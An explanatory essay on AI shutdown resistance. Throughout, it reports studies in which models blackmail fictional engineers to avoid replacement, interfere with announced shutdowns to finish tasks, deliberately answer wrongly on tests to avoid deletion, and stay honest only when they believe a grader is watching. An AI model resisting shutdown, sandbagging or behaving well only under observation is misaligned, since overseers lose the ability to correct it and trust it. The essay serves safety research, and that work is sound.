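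The robots that people most need to stop are also the most likely to have wrong estimates. Suppose a faulty robot puts the chance that its action is good at 99%, when the true chance is 20%, and its human supervisor is wrong 5% of the time. By its own calculation it should bypass her, because it would defer only to a human who is wrong at most 1% of the time. Given the true chance, acting is worth −6, while deferring to her would have been worth 1.5. The off-switch game would not protect people from this robot, though it would protect them from one that accounts for its own possible errors.

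*The shutdown problem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a system that always did what people wanted would also shut down when they wanted. But developers may fail to build such a system, and they may be unable to tell whether they have succeeded. A way to shut systems down is most useful if it still works when the rest of the design has failed.

Nobody has found an easy way to build an AI system that accepts shutdown. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that Soares and colleagues tried to adjust a system's goals so that it would accept shutdown but otherwise behave as before. At best, they could make it indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. A system whose goal was to be shut down might manipulate people into doing it. Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, attributes this objection to Soares and colleagues but considers it less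 serious than they did.

Thorstad argues that the technical solutions reduce performance too much, and that the usual arguments for needing them assume more than they prove. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat something disgusting it has found but drops it when he asks. A system could similarly have goals that shutdown would frustrate and still stop on request. The example shows that such a system is possible, but not that training will reliably produce one.

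### What models learn from text about AI

Language models learn from text that includes news, fiction and research about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such material affects how a model behaves. They trained four versions of a fairly small model from scratch, changing only what the training text contained about AI. For two versions, they added invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well in difficult situations.

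The researchers then gave each version 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. The bad action was always tempting for an AI with goals of its own, for example by helping it avoid shutdown or gain resources. The invented documents covered situations like those in the questions based on articles, but not those based on textbooks. The table shows how often each version chose the bad action.

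| Training text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, even on questions that no document had covered. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. The rate of bad actions rose from 45% to 51%, but guessing would produce 50%, so the rise could partly mean that the model had become less decisive. After the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, the model trained on bad examples did better than the one trained only on ordinary text. But bad examples that Tice and colleagues added near the end of the original training had a lasting effect.

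These models were far less capable than today's leading ones, and choosing between two written options isn't the same as acting. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a test with longer conversations. Researchers trained models on single replies that argue against shutdown by pointing to what it would destroy, such as unfinished work, then tested them in 36 new scenarios about shutdown and replacement. In one conversation that a judge scored 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, the model clearly argued for its own survival but didn't refuse or deceive anyone.

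Coverage of the June suspension is probably too small a part of any model's training text to have effects like those Tice and colleagues found. A million 1,000-word articles would equal about a quarter of the invented text they added, and leading developers train on much larger collections than they did. The coverage also mostly describes what officials and executives did, and Fable 5 didn't resist, so it contains little for a later model to imitate. Fiction and research about AI systems that resist shutdown seem more likely to influence later models.

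Researchers could test this fairly cheaply with three copies of a small model. They could train one on the real coverage, one on a version in which Fable 5 never came back, and one on unrelated news, then give all three the same shutdown scenarios.

Developers write some of the relevant text themselves. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its models. The company uses the document in training and has also used stories. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) discusses Anthropic's look back at tests from 2025 in which models from several companies sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid shutdown. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026), the company blamed this behaviour mainly on internet text that portrays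 AI as evil and eager to preserve itself.

According to Anthropic, as reported by MarketNews, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI cut such behaviour by more than a factor of three. The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have not blackmailed anyone in these tests. Anthropic also changed its training in other ways, so the stories may explain only part of the improvement.

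A model can also behave well because of what it has learned about its graders, the automated systems that score its answers in training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents describing what its grader rewards. In one test, the model could finish a task only by breaking a promise to be honest.

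| Version of o3 | Broke the promise after reading that the grader rewards finishing tasks | Broke the promise after reading that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it had read about the grader. Højmark and colleagues didn't test shutdown, and the trend was stronger in some of their tests than in others. But if the trend also holds for shutdown, a developer that rewards a model for accepting shutdown may get a model that accepts it only where a grader seems to be watching, which might not be the case in a real emergency.

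### What a model learns in conversation

Anthropic has told at least one later model, Claude Opus 5, about the June suspension through a notice in its system prompt, or standing instructions. Willison (2026) published the notice in August. It gives the dates of the suspension and the return, and explains that both came after the model's training data ends, so the notice is the model's only source for them. Anthropic instructs Opus 5 to confirm the events "accurately and matter-of-factly", to give no personal opinion on the export controls, and to check for newer information when it can search.

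Willison thought the notice was meant to prevent wrong answers. Without it, Opus 5 might tell users that no suspension had happened. Nobody seems to have tested whether the notice also affects how Opus 5 behaves when it faces a shutdown itself. There is little reason to expect a large effect, since the notice describes a reversible suspension of other models and doesn't attribute it to their conduct. A researcher could check by running the same simulated shutdowns with and without the notice.

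Many experiments have told a model that it is about to be shut down or replaced. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis, reports that in Anthropic's 2025 tests in a simulated company, leading models threatened with replacement blackmailed the responsible executive in 79% to 96% of runs. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, gave thirteen models a simple task and announced a shutdown partway through. Some models interfered with the shutdown so they could finish the task, in up to 97% of trials, despite explicit instructions to allow it.

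More recent tests give lower average rates. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in 142 scenarios in which a simulated person leaves the model to decide something about its own future. Models tried to prevent, delay or reverse the outcome in 26.4% of nearly 7,000 runs, with rates ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The measure is broad, because it also counts models that protest and then comply, or that hand the decision back to the person. Claude Haiku 5.5, at 61%, often handed the decision back.

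*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted requests to stop into records of ordinary programming work. When they could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator, seven models failed to comply only 0.8% to 3.6% of the time, depending on the type of work. Most did worse without a way to check, and some then also obeyed fake requests that the researchers had hidden in the files the models were working on. The table gives results for four of the models on one set of tasks.

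| Model | Didn't stop, with a signature check | Didn't stop, without one | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |

Much of the apparent resistance in such tests may therefore be reasonable doubt about who is asking. An operator that wants a model to stop promptly in an emergency should give it, in advance, a way to verify the order. But some models confirmed that a request was genuine and kept working anyway.

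Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most in Zhang and colleagues' scenarios but almost always stopped in Biyani and colleagues' tests. The tests differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that Biyani and colleagues mostly interrupted a task, while in Zhang and colleagues' scenarios the model often faced its own deletion. A single "shutdown resistance" score does not reliably predict what a model will do in a different situation.

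### A motive or confused instructions

Researchers disagree about why models resist shutdown. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, in *Self-preservation or instruction ambiguity*, recreated the experiment by Schlatter and colleagues and concluded that the models were confused about their instructions. In the experiment, the user asked for a set of maths answers, then announced a shutdown that would prevent the model from submitting them. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately only 7% of the time. When told in advance to allow a shutdown, it complied 84% of the time. When told clearly that shutdown took priority over the task, it complied in all 1,000 runs.

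The team then told the model that it would be wiped and replaced, which should have triggered a survival drive if it had one. It still complied every time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also stopped resisting when given the clearer instructions. Gemini's written reasoning often included speculation that the shutdown message was part of a puzzle.

Some commenters replied that this explanation isn't reassuring. A system can achieve more of almost any goal by staying on, so a model that resists shutdown to finish its maths is resisting for the reason that worries safety researchers. Clearer instructions fix one situation at a time, and nobody can anticipate every situation. The DeepMind team accepts that its instructions aren't a general remedy. The disagreement depends on whether developers will keep being able to override a model's goals by telling it what takes priority. If they can, preventing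 resistance is mostly a matter of writing careful instructions, but these may not be enough if future models acquire lasting goals in training.

Confusion about the task can't easily explain all the results. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, most models still resorted to blackmail when they had no assigned goal and their replacement would have had the same priorities. Anthropic suspected several causes, including faulty reasoning and the models' suspicion that they were being tested. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of the field, concluded that researchers can't yet use such dramatic scenarios to distinguish self-preservation from simpler behaviour triggered by the scenario itself.

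Zhang and colleagues compared scenarios that differ only in who is affected. Models deliberately gave wrong answers on a knowledge test in 24% of runs when a high score would lead to them being replaced and deleted, but in only 5% when the score had no such consequence. This suggests that some models act to protect themselves.

Other comparisons suggest different reasons for resistance. When a coding assistant had to uninstall itself and delete its memory, models resisted in 10% of runs, but in 54% if the memory also held a clinic's only copy of its notes. Resistance to a budget cut was at least as common when the cut would remove ordinary software as when it would remove the model. Both sides of the dispute are therefore partly right. The remedy depends on why a model resists, so if it is protecting a clinic's records, for example, someone should back them up.

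A model's resistance matters only if its output can affect the shutdown. *The Law of Stop* points out that a model's words do nothing until some other program carries them out, and that an instruction to stop is only one more consideration for the model to weigh. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 by cutting off access from outside, which didn't require the model's cooperation. If a model can operate other software, developers should put the shutdown controls where it can't access them, so that stopping it doesn't depend on its cooperation either.

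### Promises to models

Developers could try to make shutdown less threatening to models. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models and of future models that it uses heavily inside the company. It interviews models before retiring them and records any preferences they express about later models, but doesn't promise to act on those preferences. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement and asked for more support for users who would miss it. Anthropic then published guidance for those users.

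Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying subscribers can still use the model, and the company gave it a blog after it expressed interest in sharing its "musings". Because of the cost, Anthropic hasn't promised to do the same for other models.

The best safety argument for promising to keep a retired model's weights comes from Zhang and colleagues' results. Models blocked the outcome in 24% of runs when they faced permanent deletion, but in 12% when they faced a restricted mode instead. They gave their own fate as the reason in 10% and 3% of runs, respectively. A developer that keeps a model's weights can truthfully tell it that retirement isn't deletion. But archiving may have a smaller benefit than the restricted mode did, because an archived model stops running. According to *Model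 Welfare*, a third-party summary of one of Anthropic's reports, Anthropic's model treated retirement as acceptable if the company archived the weights instead of deleting them.

Anthropic also cites the possibility that models have experiences or preferences that matter morally, which it calls the most speculative of its reasons. Preserving the weights would let Anthropic run a model again if better evidence appeared. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi called the promises excellent first steps but wanted practical ways for people to keep using old models. thezvi also quotes a sceptic who dismissed today's models as "a stateless bag of floating point numbers", which would have nothing to lose. The Decoder was similarly unimpressed by the retirement blog in *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*.

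The interviews are weak evidence about what a model prefers, if it prefers anything. Anthropic accepts that the interview context can bias a model's answers. *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, a commentary on a later Claude model, argued that the model had learned to give approved answers about itself. If so, a model's calm acceptance of retirement and its objections are equally doubtful as evidence of its preferences.

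Promises may also have an unwanted effect, because interviews and essays in which models discuss their own retirement will probably end up in the training data of later models. Tice and colleagues' results suggest that the tone of this material could matter. Stories about models that dread retirement might teach later models to dread it too, though stories about models that accept it might help.

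A promise to a model has to be credible to work. A retired model can't report its own deletion, and outsiders can't easily check whether its archived weights still exist. Storing weights is cheap, though, so Anthropic has little reason to delete them while it remains in business. Keeping Opus 3 available is stronger evidence of good faith, because it costs more and anyone with a subscription can check.

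A developer that promises to preserve a model's weights can still take the model offline in an emergency, which it couldn't do if it had promised never to shut the model down. The promise to preserve weights could still cause a conflict if an authority ordered the developer to destroy a model because thieves might steal its weights. Anthropic could avoid having to break its own promise to preserve weights by stating in advance that the promise doesn't cover such an order.
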